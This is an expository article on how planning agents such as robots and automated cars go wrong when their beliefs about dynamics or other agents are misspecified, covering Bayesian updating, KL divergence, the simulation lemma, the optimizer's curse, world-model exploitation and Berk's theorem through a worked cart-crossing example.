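# Planning with wrong beliefs about how the environment or another agent behaves

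## Models, priors and three ways a belief about dynamics can be wrong

An agent that plans ahead compares possible actions by predicting what each would lead to. The agent may be a delivery robot, a car's automated driving system, a firm setting prices or a program that operates a computer. Its predictions come from a model of how its surroundings change, and those surroundings usually include people and machines with plans of their own. If the model is wrong, the agent can pick a bad action even if it calculates flawlessly. Statisticians, economists and robotics engineers have all studied this problem, mostly in separate literatures and with conflicting terms.

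The models are often crude, for decent reasons. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe a common starting point for tracking ground vehicles, which is to assume that the vehicle keeps its present speed and direction and to treat any acceleration as random noise. They advise moving to a model with turning or steady acceleration only if past prediction errors suggest it would help, but say that pedestrians and stop-and-go traffic may require one. A planner that relies on the simple model will predict wrongly whenever a driver brakes or speeds up on purpose. However, a robot receives new sensor data after each action and can use them to correct its plan. Much of the subject concerns whether this feedback also corrects the model, how quickly, and what happens in the meantime.

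### The parts of a planning problem

The usual formalism is the Markov decision process. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces it with the example of a robot in a room, asking what the robot's state is, what happens after each action, whether the next state is deterministic or random, and whether the robot should pursue immediate or long-term reward.

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment, and an *action* is something the agent can do in it. The *dynamics* are the rule, usually probabilistic, for how the state changes after each action. They are written P(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ comes next if the agent takes action a in state s. The dynamics include how other agents behave. A payoff r(s, a, s′) assigns a number to each step, and each step of delay multiplies a payoff's weight by a discount factor δ, where 0 ≤ δ < 1. A *policy* is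 a rule that gives an action for every state or, more generally, for every history of states and actions.

The *expected value* of an action is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. When decisions follow one another, the payoff has to include what the next state is worth, which leads to the Bellman equation:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( r(s, a, s′) + δ V(s′) )

Here V(s) is the value of state s to an agent that chooses well from then on, and the sum runs over all possible next states s′. An agent that does not know the true dynamics solves the same equation with its own estimate in place of P. The values it computes are correct for the estimated dynamics, which may differ from the true ones, and solving the equation does not reveal any difference.

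According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the formalism's usefulness depends on whether the state captures the information needed for the decision. If a robot records a cart's position but not its speed, situations that look identical to the robot can turn out very differently.

### The crossing example

A toy problem with this feature can illustrate most of the theory. A robot needs 4 seconds to cross a lane, and a cart appears 10 metres away. Some carts are slow and some are fast, and the robot cannot tell which kind it faces when it must decide whether to cross.

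| | Slow cart | Fast cart |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 1 m/s | 3 m/s |
| Arrives after | 10 s | 3.3 s |
| Payoff if the robot crosses | 10 (safe) | −90 (collision) |
| Payoff if the robot waits | 8 | 8 |
| True share of carts | 0.8 | 0.2 |

Carts keep coming, each cart's speed is independent of the speeds before it, and a collision is harmful but doesn't end the sequence. So the only unknown in the dynamics is p, the share of fast carts. The true value of p is 0.2, but the robot's prior mean is 0.01, so it initially underestimates the danger by a factor of twenty.

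The example has two versions, which differ only in what the robot finds out afterwards. In *speed seen*, the robot learns each cart's speed whether or not it crosses, perhaps because a sensor beside the lane reports it. In *speed hidden*, the robot learns a cart's speed only if it crosses. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) makes the same distinction central to its survey of the economics literature, treating data that arrive regardless of what the agent does separately from data that the agent's own actions shape.

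### Prior, posterior and Bayes' rule

A "belief" in this literature is a set of probabilities that the agent calculates with, and the word implies nothing about a mental life. Each candidate for the dynamics is a model, m; in the crossing example every value of p is one. The *prior* is the agent's probabilities over models before it takes observations into account, and the *posterior* is its probabilities afterwards. The *model class* is the set of models to which the prior gives any weight. Bayes' rule connects prior and posterior:

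P(m | data) = P(data | m) × P(m) / P(data)

The likelihood, P(data | m), is the probability that model m gave to what the agent observed. The denominator, P(data), is the average of the likelihoods over the model class, weighted by the prior. Dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to one. A model gains weight if its likelihood is above this average and loses weight if it is below.

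Suppose the robot considers only two values of p, 0.01 and 0.2. A fast cart is twenty times as probable if p = 0.2, so seeing one multiplies the odds in favour of 0.2 by 20. Seeing a slow cart multiplies those odds by 0.8/0.99, or about 0.81, so it takes about fourteen slow carts to cancel one fast one.

To plan, the agent averages the predictions of its models, weighting each by its current probability. The probability that the next cart is fast is therefore the mean of the robot's belief about p. For a decision that looks no further ahead than this cart, only the prior's mean matters, here 0.01. The rest of the prior's shape determines how far the mean moves as carts arrive, so two robots that make the same prediction for the first cart can make very different ones after seeing the same fifty carts.

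A prior can be a modelling assumption that need not be anyone's sincere opinion. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, treat it this way. They describe it as often chosen to stabilise the estimates, and they insist that data can test it like any other assumption. This description suits engineered systems well, since a robot's prior typically comes from a designer's choice or a training set.

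### KL divergence

Comparing wrong models requires some measure of how wrong each one is. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler or *KL divergence*. Take data y drawn from the true distribution q, compute how much larger the log-likelihood is under q than under the model m, and average:

KL(q ‖ m) = Σ q(y) × log( q(y) / m(y) )

The result is never negative. It is zero only when m and q give the same probabilities, and it is infinite if m rules out something that actually happens. For an event with two outcomes, such as a cart that is either fast or slow, Esponda and Pouzo give the formula

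KL(p ‖ θ) = p log(p/θ) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − θ))

where p is the true probability and θ the model's. With p = 0.2 and θ = 0.01, and natural logarithms, this comes to 0.599 − 0.170, or about 0.43. The number has a direct meaning. In a contest between those two values of p, each cart that the robot observes shifts the log-odds towards the truth by 0.43 on average, which multiplies the odds by roughly 1.5.

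KL divergence is not a distance, because it changes when the truth and the model swap places. If only one cart in a hundred were fast and the robot expected one in five, the divergence would be about 0.18, and evidence against the error would build up less than half as quickly. The divergence measures how well a model predicts and does not include payoffs, so a model with a small divergence can still be badly wrong about the quantity a decision depends on. Gelman and Shalizi similarly note that in statistical inference, the model closest to the truth in this sense may give inaccurate values for the parameters a scientist cares about.

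When actions affect what the agent observes, the definition must also account for how often each state-action pair occurs. Esponda and Pouzo (2021), in *Equilibrium in misspecified Markov decision processes*, compute the divergence for each pair, then average the divergences, weighted by these frequencies. The *best-fitting model* is the member of the model class with the smallest average. A pair that never occurs has zero weight, so a model can be badly wrong about an untried action and still fit perfectly.

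### Underweighting, exclusion and identification failure

A prior *underweights the truth* when it gives the true dynamics positive but too little probability. Suppose the robot's prior over p is the Beta(1, 99) distribution, a smooth curve that piles up near zero and has a mean of 0.01. It gives a probability of about 2.5 in ten billion to the possibility that a fifth or more of the carts are fast. That is a very confident mistake, but the curve never touches zero between 0 and 1, so enough evidence can in principle overturn it. (Strictly, a smooth prior gives zero probability to any single value of p. The condition that matters is that it gives some weight to every neighbourhood of the truth, however small. Esponda and Pouzo call such a prior "thick".)

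Experience can correct a poor prior in principle, but this may take a long time. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, note that a vanishingly small weight on the true environment, a "grain of truth", is sufficient over a very long run of decisions. Their counterexample is a news site that recommends articles to a new visitor and may get only a few attempts before the visitor leaves. Similarly, a robot may have a collision before it has had time to correct its prior.

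A prior *excludes the truth* when the true dynamics lie outside the model class. If a designer, confident that fast carts are rare, allows only values of p up to 0.05, no number of fast carts will bring the robot's estimate to 0.2, because Bayes' rule multiplies prior weights by likelihoods and a weight of zero stays zero. Gelman and Shalizi write that for a Bayesian agent "the truth must, so to speak, be always already partially believed". *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives a simpler example with three possible parameters, A, B and C, in which the agent splits its belief evenly between A and B but the true parameter is C.

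Exclusion happens more easily than the example of the cap suggests. A robot that considers every value of p from 0 to 1 still leaves out worlds in which carts accelerate when the lane looks empty, or in which fast carts come in bunches. Gelman and Shalizi write that they have never seen a social-science model that came close to containing all the systematic influences at work. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about, gives a more general reason to expect exclusion, which is that such an agent is smaller than its world and cannot hold a complete model of it. The essay uses "realizability" for the assumption that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Adding a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", does not easily restore realizability, because the agent would need to know how probable its data are under that hypothesis.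 Even if it knew this, Gelman and Shalizi point out, the catch-all would generally have a large effect on the posterior.

The literature uses "misspecified prior" for both errors, which causes confusion. Fudenberg, Romanyuk and Strack (2017), in *Active learning with a misspecified prior*, mean a prior that assigns probability 0 to the true state of the world. Simchowitz and colleagues mean a prior whose weights differ from the true ones, and they measure the harm by the size of the difference. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Machine Learning* (2024) defines it as a different distribution over the same parameters with the likelihoods unchanged, which is broad enough to cover either error. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, call a *model* misspecified if no parameter in it reproduces the true distribution of rewards for every action.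 They place the fault in the likelihood and contrast this with the faulty prior of Fudenberg and colleagues. That contrast seems partly a matter of description, since one can always treat a missing model as a member of a larger family with a prior weight of zero. The difference between a small weight and zero is substantive, because no amount of data can raise the probability of the truth if its prior weight is zero.

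*Identification failure* is a different kind of error, and it can occur even when nothing is wrong with the agent's prior. The true dynamics are in the model class, but the data the agent gathers cannot distinguish them from false ones. Suppose the robot in the speed-hidden version waits for every cart. Every value of p then predicts that the robot will observe nothing, so every value fits perfectly and the posterior after a thousand carts is the same as the prior. Esponda and Pouzo call a problem weakly identified if all the best-fitting models agree about the actions the agent actually takes, and identified if they agree about every action. The waiting robot's problem is only weakly identified, because its models agree about waiting but disagree about what happens if it crosses, which is the one thing it would need to know.

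In Gelman and Shalizi's summary of the classical theorems on Bayesian learning, beliefs settle on the truth if the prior's support contains it and the data are rich enough for some method to recover it. Exclusion violates the first condition, and identification failure violates the second. A prior that underweights the truth still satisfies the first condition, and more of the same data will help it. The waiting robot would have to act differently, because more of the same data does not help it, and an agent that has excluded the truth needs a larger model class.

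An agent can make several of these errors at once. Esponda and Pouzo analyse an investor who treats two kinds of economic shock as independent when they are correlated, so the true dynamics are outside the model class. In one of the steady states they find (a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which action and belief support each other), the investor also believes that saving has no effect on future wealth. The investor therefore saves nothing and never observes anything that contradicts this belief.

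## How a wrong belief changes the chosen plan

Before the first cart has passed, the crossing robot has only its prior to go on. Crossing pays 10 if the cart is slow and −90 if it is fast, so the expected payoff is

10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p

Waiting always yields 8. The robot should therefore cross if p, the share of fast carts, is below 0.02, and wait if it is above. With a prior mean of 0.01, the robot expects 9 from crossing, so it crosses. But the true share is 0.2, so crossing yields −10 per cart on average, 18 less than waiting.

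### The decision threshold

Whether the estimate falls above or below 0.02 matters more here than the size of the error. A robot that estimated p at 0.03 would be wrong by a factor of almost seven but would lose nothing, because it would still correctly wait. If its estimate dropped from 0.021 to 0.019, it would no longer wait and would lose the full 18. Lowering the estimate further, even to one in a million, would do no more harm in this decision.

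Compared with waiting, crossing gains 2 if the cart is slow and loses 98 if it is fast, so the threshold is 2/(2 + 98) = 0.02. These unequal payoffs also make underestimating p much worse than overestimating it. If the robot put p at 0.2 when the truth was 0.01, it would wait needlessly and lose 1 per cart on average, while the opposite mistake would lose 18.

When the stakes are higher, even small errors in probability can cause large losses. Suppose a collision has a payoff of −9,990. The threshold falls to 0.0002, and a robot that estimates p at 0.0001 when the true value is 0.01 loses 98 per cart on average, although its estimate is off by less than one percentage point.

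The robot expects 9 and gets −10, so its disappointment, the amount by which it overrates its plan, is 19. Its loss is only 18, because it preferred crossing (9) to waiting (8) by a margin of 1. In general, the loss equals the amount by which the planner overrates the plan it chose, plus the amount by which it underrates the best plan, minus the margin by which it preferred its choice. A planner can therefore badly misjudge its plan's value and still lose nothing, as long as it ranks the plans correctly.

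### Errors over a long plan

A longer plan applies the same model more times, so small errors at each step can add up. The standard result about this is the *simulation lemma*, which Kearns and Singh (2002) proved in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. They were designing an algorithm that explores an unknown environment and has to decide when it has visited a state often enough to rely on its estimates there. They showed that if every estimated probability is within some small distance of the true one, any policy is worth nearly the same in the model as in reality.

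*An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) states the lemma in the L1 norm, which is easier to interpret. For a given state, the L1 error is the absolute difference between the true and estimated probabilities of each possible next state, summed over all of them. An L1 error of 0.02 means that the model assigns 0.01 of the probability to the wrong next states.

The derivation is short. Take a fixed policy, payoffs that lie between 0 and 1 and that the agent knows, a discount factor δ, and an L1 error of at most ε in every state. Let V be the policy's true value and V̂ its value in the model, with P and P̂ the corresponding dynamics. Subtracting one Bellman equation from the other gives

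V − V̂ = δP(V − V̂) + δ(P − P̂)V̂

The first term on the right carries over the gap from the next step. If Δ is the largest gap in any state, this term is at most δΔ. The second term is the new error that this step adds. No value can exceed 1/(1 − δ), and because the differences between P and P̂ sum to zero, only half of that range counts. The new error is therefore at most δε/(2(1 − δ)). Putting the two together and solving for Δ gives

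Δ ≤ δε / (2(1 − δ)²)

With δ = 0.99 and ε = 0.02, the bound is 99. The largest possible value is 100, so the bound rules out almost nothing. A shorter horizon lowers the bound considerably, because the bound contains the square of 1/(1 − δ), which is roughly the number of steps that matter. At δ = 0.9, the same error gives a bound of 0.9 out of a possible 10.

The bound is pessimistic partly because of how it is proved. Lobel and Parr point out that the recursion counts another 1% of the probability as misplaced at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. They instead track the overlap between the true and predicted distributions over states, which retains at least 99% of its value at each step. This lowers the bound to about 49.7.

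No proof can do better, because they also give an example that reaches this figure. It has two states, one that pays 1 at every step and one that pays 0 forever. Suppose that a working robot has a 1% chance per step of breaking down for good, and that its model leaves this out. The robot expects 100 and gets about 50.3. (Lobel and Parr put the breakdown in the model and leave it out of reality, but the arithmetic is the same.)

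The results above concern the value of one fixed policy. The loss from *choosing* a policy with the wrong model can be up to twice as large, because the planner may both overrate the policy it chooses and underrate the best one. Even the improved bound then allows a loss of 99.5 out of 100, so a small error per step is not, by itself, evidence that a long plan is safe. These are worst cases, not predictions of the loss from a typical model error. For example, if breakdowns are equally likely whatever the robot does, leaving them out of the model may not change its choice.

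### Smooth problems and problems with cliffs

In some problems, wrong beliefs do much less harm. In linear-quadratic control, the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise, and the cost grows with the square of the deviation from a target. An engineer can estimate the dynamics and then design the controller as if the estimate were exact, an approach called certainty equivalence. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that the extra cost of doing this grows with the square of the error in the estimated dynamics, so halving the error cuts the extra cost to about a quarter. The error from N samples generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the extra cost shrinks in proportion to 1/N.

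The result holds only if the error is small enough, as a one-dimensional case shows. Let the deviation at the next step be a·x + u plus noise, where x is the current deviation and u is an action that carries no penalty. The best action is −a·x, which leaves only the noise. If the controller's estimate of a is wrong by e, a fraction e of the current deviation remains at the next step, and the long-run average of the squared deviation is 1/(1 − e²) times the minimum. An error of 0.1 raises this average by 1%, an error of 0.5 raises it by 33%, and an error of 0.9 makes it more than five times as large. If e reaches 1, the deviation grows without limit.

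Proofs for the general case apply only when the error is very small. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) gives a quadratic bound for errors below 1/(256n⁵), where n reflects the system's long-run cost. If n is 2, the limit is about 0.00012. The one-dimensional case suggests that real systems can tolerate much larger errors than these proofs allow. Mania and colleagues note that for larger errors, a robust controller, which is designed to allow for model error, has the advantage. Its extra cost grows in proportion to the error, which is worse when errors are tiny, but its guarantee covers errors for which certainty equivalence may fail to keep the system stable.

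Small errors do little harm in these problems because a slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong action. The loss curve is flat near the best action, so a slightly wrong action does almost as well. Neither is true for the crossing robot. It switches directly from waiting to crossing when its estimate passes 0.02, and a collision is much worse than a near miss.

The second difficulty would remain even if the robot had a continuous choice. Suppose the robot can see that the cart is slow, can delay its start, and earns a small reward for each extra second of loading. If it believes the cart moves at exactly 1 m/s, it expects the cart after 10 seconds, and its best plan is to clear the lane as shortly before then as possible. Say it sets off at 5.95 seconds and clears the lane at 9.95. A cart moving just 1% faster arrives at 9.90 seconds and hits it. In a model without uncertainty,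 a safety margin only reduces the reward, so a good optimiser will remove it.

### A bound for wrong priors

An agent that makes a series of decisions can also learn along the way. Simchowitz and colleagues bound the total cost of starting such a series with the wrong prior. They study *Thompson sampling*, in which the agent draws one model at random from its posterior before each decision and takes the action that is best under that model. Over H decisions, the expected total reward with the wrong prior differs from the expected total with the right one by at most

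2 × H² × ε × B

Here ε is the total variation distance between the two priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst actions. The "right" prior is the distribution the environment is actually drawn from, such as the mix of tastes among visitors to a news site.

H appears squared because an early mistake affects what the agent sees later. At each decision, the wrong prior changes the agent's choice with an average probability of at most 2ε, so the probability that it changes any choice in the series is at most 2Hε. A changed series can lose up to B at each of its H steps. The square is unavoidable in the worst case, since Simchowitz and colleagues also construct pairs of priors for which the loss is about a quarter of the bound.

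No agent can lose more than H × B in total, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(2H). For ten decisions, ε must be below 0.05. If the agent's prior excludes every environment that occurs, ε is 1, its maximum, and the bound is at least twice the largest possible loss. A prior that excludes only some of these environments gives a smaller ε, but ε is still at least the probability that an excluded environment occurs.

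The bound is also of little use for many priors that include the true environment but give it too little weight. The crossing robot faces a single environment, in which p is 0.2. A prior that gives this environment a weight of w is at a distance of 1 − w from the truth, so ε is close to 1 when the prior has only a "grain of truth", meaning a small positive w. The bound is useful mainly for an agent that faces many different tasks and is slightly wrong about their proportions.

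The effect of a wrong belief also depends on how the agent turns beliefs into actions. Simchowitz and colleagues prove their result for algorithms whose choice probabilities change gradually with the posterior, as they do in Thompson sampling. The result does not cover a planner that always takes the action with the highest expected value, because an arbitrarily small change in its belief can change its choice. Kawaguchi and Araya-López (2013) studied a different family of algorithms in *A Greedy Approximation of Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Probably Optimistic Transition Model*. Their planner, which explores less than its rivals, outperformed them when the prior was reasonable but did worse when it was badly misleading.

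### Choosing among many plans

A planner usually compares far more than two plans, and the one with the highest estimate is likely to be overrated, even if the planner does not overrate plans on average. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and analysed it for business decisions.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, proves that the expected disappointment, the average amount by which a planner overrates its chosen plan, is never negative. The chosen plan has an estimate at least as high as that of the truly best plan, and a true value no higher. The planner therefore overrates its choice by at least as much as it overrates the best plan, and for the best plan the error averages zero. With independent, normally distributed errors, the expected disappointment is 0.85 standard deviations for three equally good plans and 1.54 for ten.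 It shrinks as the differences in true value grow, because the best plan is then chosen more often for its true value rather than because of a favorable error.

For example, a robot might choose between a familiar route worth exactly 9 and new routes that are each truly worth 8. Its estimate for each new route is right on average but has a standard deviation of 2. With one new route, the robot wrongly prefers it 31% of the time. With ten, the robot wrongly prefers a new route 97.5% of the time, even though its individual estimates are no less accurate. The highest of the ten estimates averages about 11.1.

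This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Smith and Winkler point out that estimates often share inputs, so their errors tend to rise and fall together, which reduces the effect. If the crossing robot compares ten ways of crossing, all ten rely on the same estimate of p, so an error in p does little to favour one over another, but it does favour all of them over waiting.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, which pulls extreme estimates towards the average. If the prior is right, the expected disappointment disappears. Ben-Haim asks where the required probabilities would come from, which is a serious objection when the planner's prior may itself be wrong.

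### Planning in learned world models

The same problem affects robots that plan with a *world model*, a neural network trained to predict what will happen after each action. A common planning method, the cross-entropy method, samples many action sequences, keeps those that the model scores best, samples new ones similar to them, and repeats. Each round again favours plans that the model may score too highly. Researchers call the result *model exploitation*. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines it as a reversed ranking, in which one policy does better than another in the model but worse in reality. The crossing robot's mistake also fits this definition.

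Several experiments from 2026 found that more planning can produce worse plans. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven of them, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan from the same search had solved. These figures leave out problems that only the final plan solved, so they do not give the net effect. With the standard planner, longer planning increased the model's confidence while the plans got worse. Scores based on the model's predictions could not separate the bad plans from the good ones, which is unsurprising because the planner had selected every plan for its good prediction.

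*When More Planning Hurts* (2026) isolates the effect in a task where a robot has to push a block into position. The experiment varied the number of updates to the plan in one round of planning and left the other rounds unchanged. The robot succeeded with four updates in that round. With twelve, the plan had a better predicted score, but the robot failed because the pusher didn't end up in the right place, which success also required. The experiment covers only one scene, so it is little evidence of how common such failures are.

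Training can also exploit errors in a world model. *Reinforcement learning* adjusts a robot's policy step by step towards whatever earns more reward, and the robot may practise inside a world model to save time. According to *WoVR* (2026), prediction errors build up over long imagined sequences until the model shows physically impossible successes, and training then pushes the policy towards them. *WoVR* starts some sequences close to the task's critical moments so that fewer errors build up. *Back on Track* (2026) instead restricts the search to actions similar to those in the model's training data, which reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it.

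Other results are more reassuring. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task in which a two-link arm has to swing itself upright. The paper attributes this to the planner looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) tested whether planners that follow the model's gradients overestimate their returns more than planners that sample, since following gradients might find the model's errors more efficiently. At the shortest horizon, every planner overestimated its return by nearly the same amount, between 2.05 and 2.19, which the paper attributes to a value estimate that is biased upward by design. When the planners looked three times as far ahead, the overestimates rose to between 2.41 and 2.56. One purely gradient-based planner then overestimated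 the most, but a hybrid of the two approaches did no worse than sampling.

A plan can fail even when the model is accurate. *Search or Scoring?* (2026) cites work in which the cross-entropy method, given a limited budget, failed with perfect dynamics. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) defines model error as the lowest failure rate that any planner could achieve using only the model's scores and the same computing budget, and it counts all remaining failures as search error. If stopping the search early would have avoided a failure, that failure therefore counts as search error, even though an error in the model made it possible. A planner can exploit a model's error only if the search finds that error, so a model that works well with one planner may fail with a stronger one.

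### A pedestrian behind a parked bus

In *Towards Intelligible Human-Robot Interaction*, Chen, Huang and Chen (2026) varied a planner's initial belief and counted the collisions. In their simulation, a car travelling at 10 m/s approaches a large obstacle, such as a bus, with a pedestrian hidden behind it. The pedestrian hesitates, speeds up as the car gets close, turns back, stops in the road, or rushes out when the car is only 10 to 15 metres away.

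The car's belief is a set of weighted hypotheses, some with a pedestrian at a particular position and some with no pedestrian. Its initial belief in a pedestrian is the total weight of the hypotheses that include one. Every tenth of a second, the planner samples possible manoeuvres, simulates them against the hypotheses and carries out the first action of the resulting plan. The planner favours plans that make progress, avoid collisions and reveal what is behind the obstacle. Chen and colleagues ran 600 simulations for each initial belief.

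| Initial belief in a pedestrian | Collisions, all behaviours | Collisions, pedestrian rushes out | Average time to pass (runs without a collision) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75.0% | 100% | 6.4 s |
| 0.2 | 29.3% | 46.7% | 7.1 s |
| 0.4 | 12.0% | 10.8% | 7.8 s |
| 0.8 | 5.3% | 0% | 8.7 s |

When the car started with zero belief that a pedestrian was present, none of its hypotheses contained one, so no manoeuvre looked dangerous. In the run that Chen and colleagues plot, the car kept its speed, took no evasive action and hit the pedestrian. A planner that reacted only to visible pedestrians did about as badly, colliding in 82.2% of runs.

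Raising the belief from 0 to 0.2 prevented more collisions than raising it from 0.2 to 0.8. Unlike the crossing robot, the car can slow down by varying amounts, and even a low belief made it slow somewhat. The benefit depended on the pedestrian. With a hesitant pedestrian, a belief of 0.2 cut collisions from 39.2% to 3.3% of runs, but with one who suddenly sped up, the car still collided in 44.2% of runs.

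Every run contained a pedestrian, so even 0.8 was an underestimate, and the experiment never penalised a false alarm. It therefore cannot show which belief would be best on real streets, where most parked buses hide nobody. The last column gives some idea of how much caution slows the car, which took about a third longer to pass at 0.8 than at 0. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the simulation was idealised, and they have not yet tested the planner on a physical vehicle.

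A reasonable starting belief could still become wrong during the drive. While the obstacle blocks the car's view, a rule in the planner prevents the failure to detect a pedestrian from counting as evidence that none is there. In a run without this rule, the estimated probability of a pedestrian fell to zero, the car accelerated, and it detected the pedestrian too late to avoid a collision.

Wrong beliefs about movement also caused collisions. In all the runs in the table, 30% of the planner's hypotheses included abnormal movements, such as a sudden surge or freeze. When Chen and colleagues removed these movements and kept the initial belief at 0.8, collisions rose from 5.3% to 9.5%. Most of these collisions involved pedestrians who turned back or suddenly sped up. The planner gave a high probability to someone being behind the bus, but assumed that person would keep walking normally.

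## What observations teach when the truth has little or no prior weight

In the speed-seen version of the crossing example, crossing has no value as an experiment, because the robot learns each cart's speed anyway. The best policy under its beliefs is simply to cross whenever its current estimate of p, the share of fast carts, is below 0.02. How much harm a bad prior does depends on how fast the evidence moves that estimate, and on whether it can move far enough. (Agents whose choices shape their data have further problems.)

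### Correcting a belief that underweights the truth

With the Beta(1, 99) prior, the estimate after n carts, k of them fast, is (1 + k)/(100 + n). One fast cart is never enough to change the plan, because even if it comes first, the estimate only rises to 2/101, just below 0.02. With two fast carts the estimate is 3/(100 + n), which exceeds 0.02 when n is at most 49. So the robot stops crossing at the second fast cart if that cart is among the first 49. Since one cart in five is fast, the second fast cart comes tenth on average, and the chance that it comes after the 49th is only about 1 in 4,200.

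By then the robot has had two collisions and has lost 180 on average compared with waiting. If the second fast cart is the tenth cart, the robot's estimate of the probability that a cart is fast is still only 3/110, or 0.027, when the truth is 0.2. After 1,000 carts, 200 of them fast, the estimate has only reached 0.183. The robot makes the right decision long before its estimate is accurate, because the estimate only has to pass the threshold.

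The delay depends on the truth's prior weight and on how much evidence each cart adds. Suppose the robot considers only two values of p, 0.01 and 0.2, and gives the true value, 0.2, a weight of one in a million. The log-odds of the truth start at about −13.8. Each cart adds the KL divergence, 0.43 nats (units of natural logarithm), on average, so the odds are even after about 32 carts. The plan changes sooner, after about 26 carts, because the robot's estimate of p passes 0.02 once the weight on 0.2 reaches 1/19.

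Actual runs vary a good deal around these figures because each fast cart adds 3.0 nats of evidence, while each slow one subtracts only 0.2. Five fast carts are enough if they all come within the first 24 carts, which happens in 54% of runs.

The general rule, for a prior weight w on the truth and a single rival hypothesis, is

delay ≈ log(1/w) / KL(truth ‖ rival)

The delay before the correction depends on the logarithm of w, so cutting w from one in a million to one in a trillion only doubles it. The divergence matters more. If the true share of fast carts is 0.03 and the robot's two hypotheses are 0.01 and 0.03, each cart adds only 0.013 nats on average, and the correction takes about 1,050 carts when w is one in a million.

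| Robot's prior | True share of fast carts | Carts before it stops crossing | Collisions by then | Total loss compared with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) | 0.2 | about 10 | 2 | 180 |
| 0.01 or 0.2, with one in a million on 0.2 | 0.2 | about 26 | about 5 | about 470 |
| 0.01 or 0.03, with one in a million on 0.03 | 0.03 | about 1,050 | about 31 | about 1,050 |

In the last row, crossing is worse than waiting by only 1 per cart instead of 18. The total loss is still the largest of the three, because an error that causes a small loss each time can also leave little evidence.

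The rule can be too pessimistic for a smooth prior. The Beta(1, 99) prior gives values of p of at least 0.2 so little weight that the rule would suggest a delay of about 52 carts instead of ten. But the prior gives 13.5% to values above 0.02, and waiting is the better action at every one of those values. The plan depends on the total prior weight on all the models that imply the better action, including those far from the truth.

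Even an agent whose prior gives the truth positive weight may never come to believe it. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, recalls results by Diaconis and Freedman in which even natural-looking priors fail when the model class is infinitely rich. Li and Pei (2020), in *Misspecified Beliefs about Time Lags*, show that an agent that is wrong about how long its actions take to work can keep switching between them and keep assigning a low probability to the truth about their effects.

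### Berk's theorem

Berk (1966) showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that if the truth has no prior weight, the posterior concentrates on the models that fit it best. In the form that later authors use, the theorem measures how well a model m fits the true distribution q by the divergence KL(q ‖ m). For every ε > 0, the total posterior probability of the models whose divergence exceeds the smallest in the class of models considered by more than ε goes to zero as the data accumulate.

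Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a general version of the theorem for independent observations from one fixed distribution. They require that the smallest divergence is finite, that the prior gives enough weight to models close to the best-fitting one, that the class is not too complex, and that likelihood ratios satisfy a technical bound. The finiteness condition excludes a robot whose models all give fast carts zero probability. When the robot saw its first fast cart, Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero.

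The gap in log-likelihood between the best-fitting model and any worse one grows in proportion to the number of observations, so the odds in favor of the best-fitting model grow exponentially. The prior contributes only a fixed factor to those odds, which the data eventually outweigh. Two robots with quite different priors over the same model class will therefore end up with the same wrong belief, and their agreement is no evidence that they are right.

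More than one value can fit best. Suppose the true share of fast carts is 0.2 and the robot considers only 0.01 and 0.6515. These two values have almost exactly the same divergence from the truth, about 0.43. With an exact tie, the log-odds between them would wander like a gambler's winnings in a fair game, with no drift toward either value. The robot would become nearly certain of one value, then of the other, and would alternate between spells of crossing and spells of waiting forever. Berk's paper includes an example in which the posterior never converges for this kind of reason. In *Consistency a Posteriori* (1970), Berk later gave conditions under which the posterior does settle on one point, and found that it does so under mild assumptions for exponential models, a family that includes simple counts of fast and slow carts.

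Data from a real environment are rarely independent, since the state at one moment affects the next. Shalizi extends the theorem to dependent data, provided each model's log-likelihood per observation converges to a long-run average. A model's posterior density then shrinks exponentially, at a rate equal to the gap between its long-run divergence and the smallest divergence in the class. The proof requires a prior that suits the process generating the data, and Shalizi could not find conditions on the prior alone that would guarantee convergence when every model is wrong.

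### A robot with capped beliefs

Suppose the designer caps p at 0.015 instead of the 0.05 used in the earlier example of exclusion. The value within the cap closest to the truth is then 0.015, with a divergence of 0.35, compared with 0.43 for p = 0.01. Because of this difference of 0.077, observing 100 carts typically multiplies the odds of 0.015 against 0.01 by about 2,200.

The robot's estimate moves in the right direction, from about 0.01 to 0.015, but then stays there. At p = 0.015, crossing looks worth 10 − 1.5 = 8.5, which is more than the 8 from waiting. So the robot crosses for ever, however many collisions it has, and loses 18 per cart on average.

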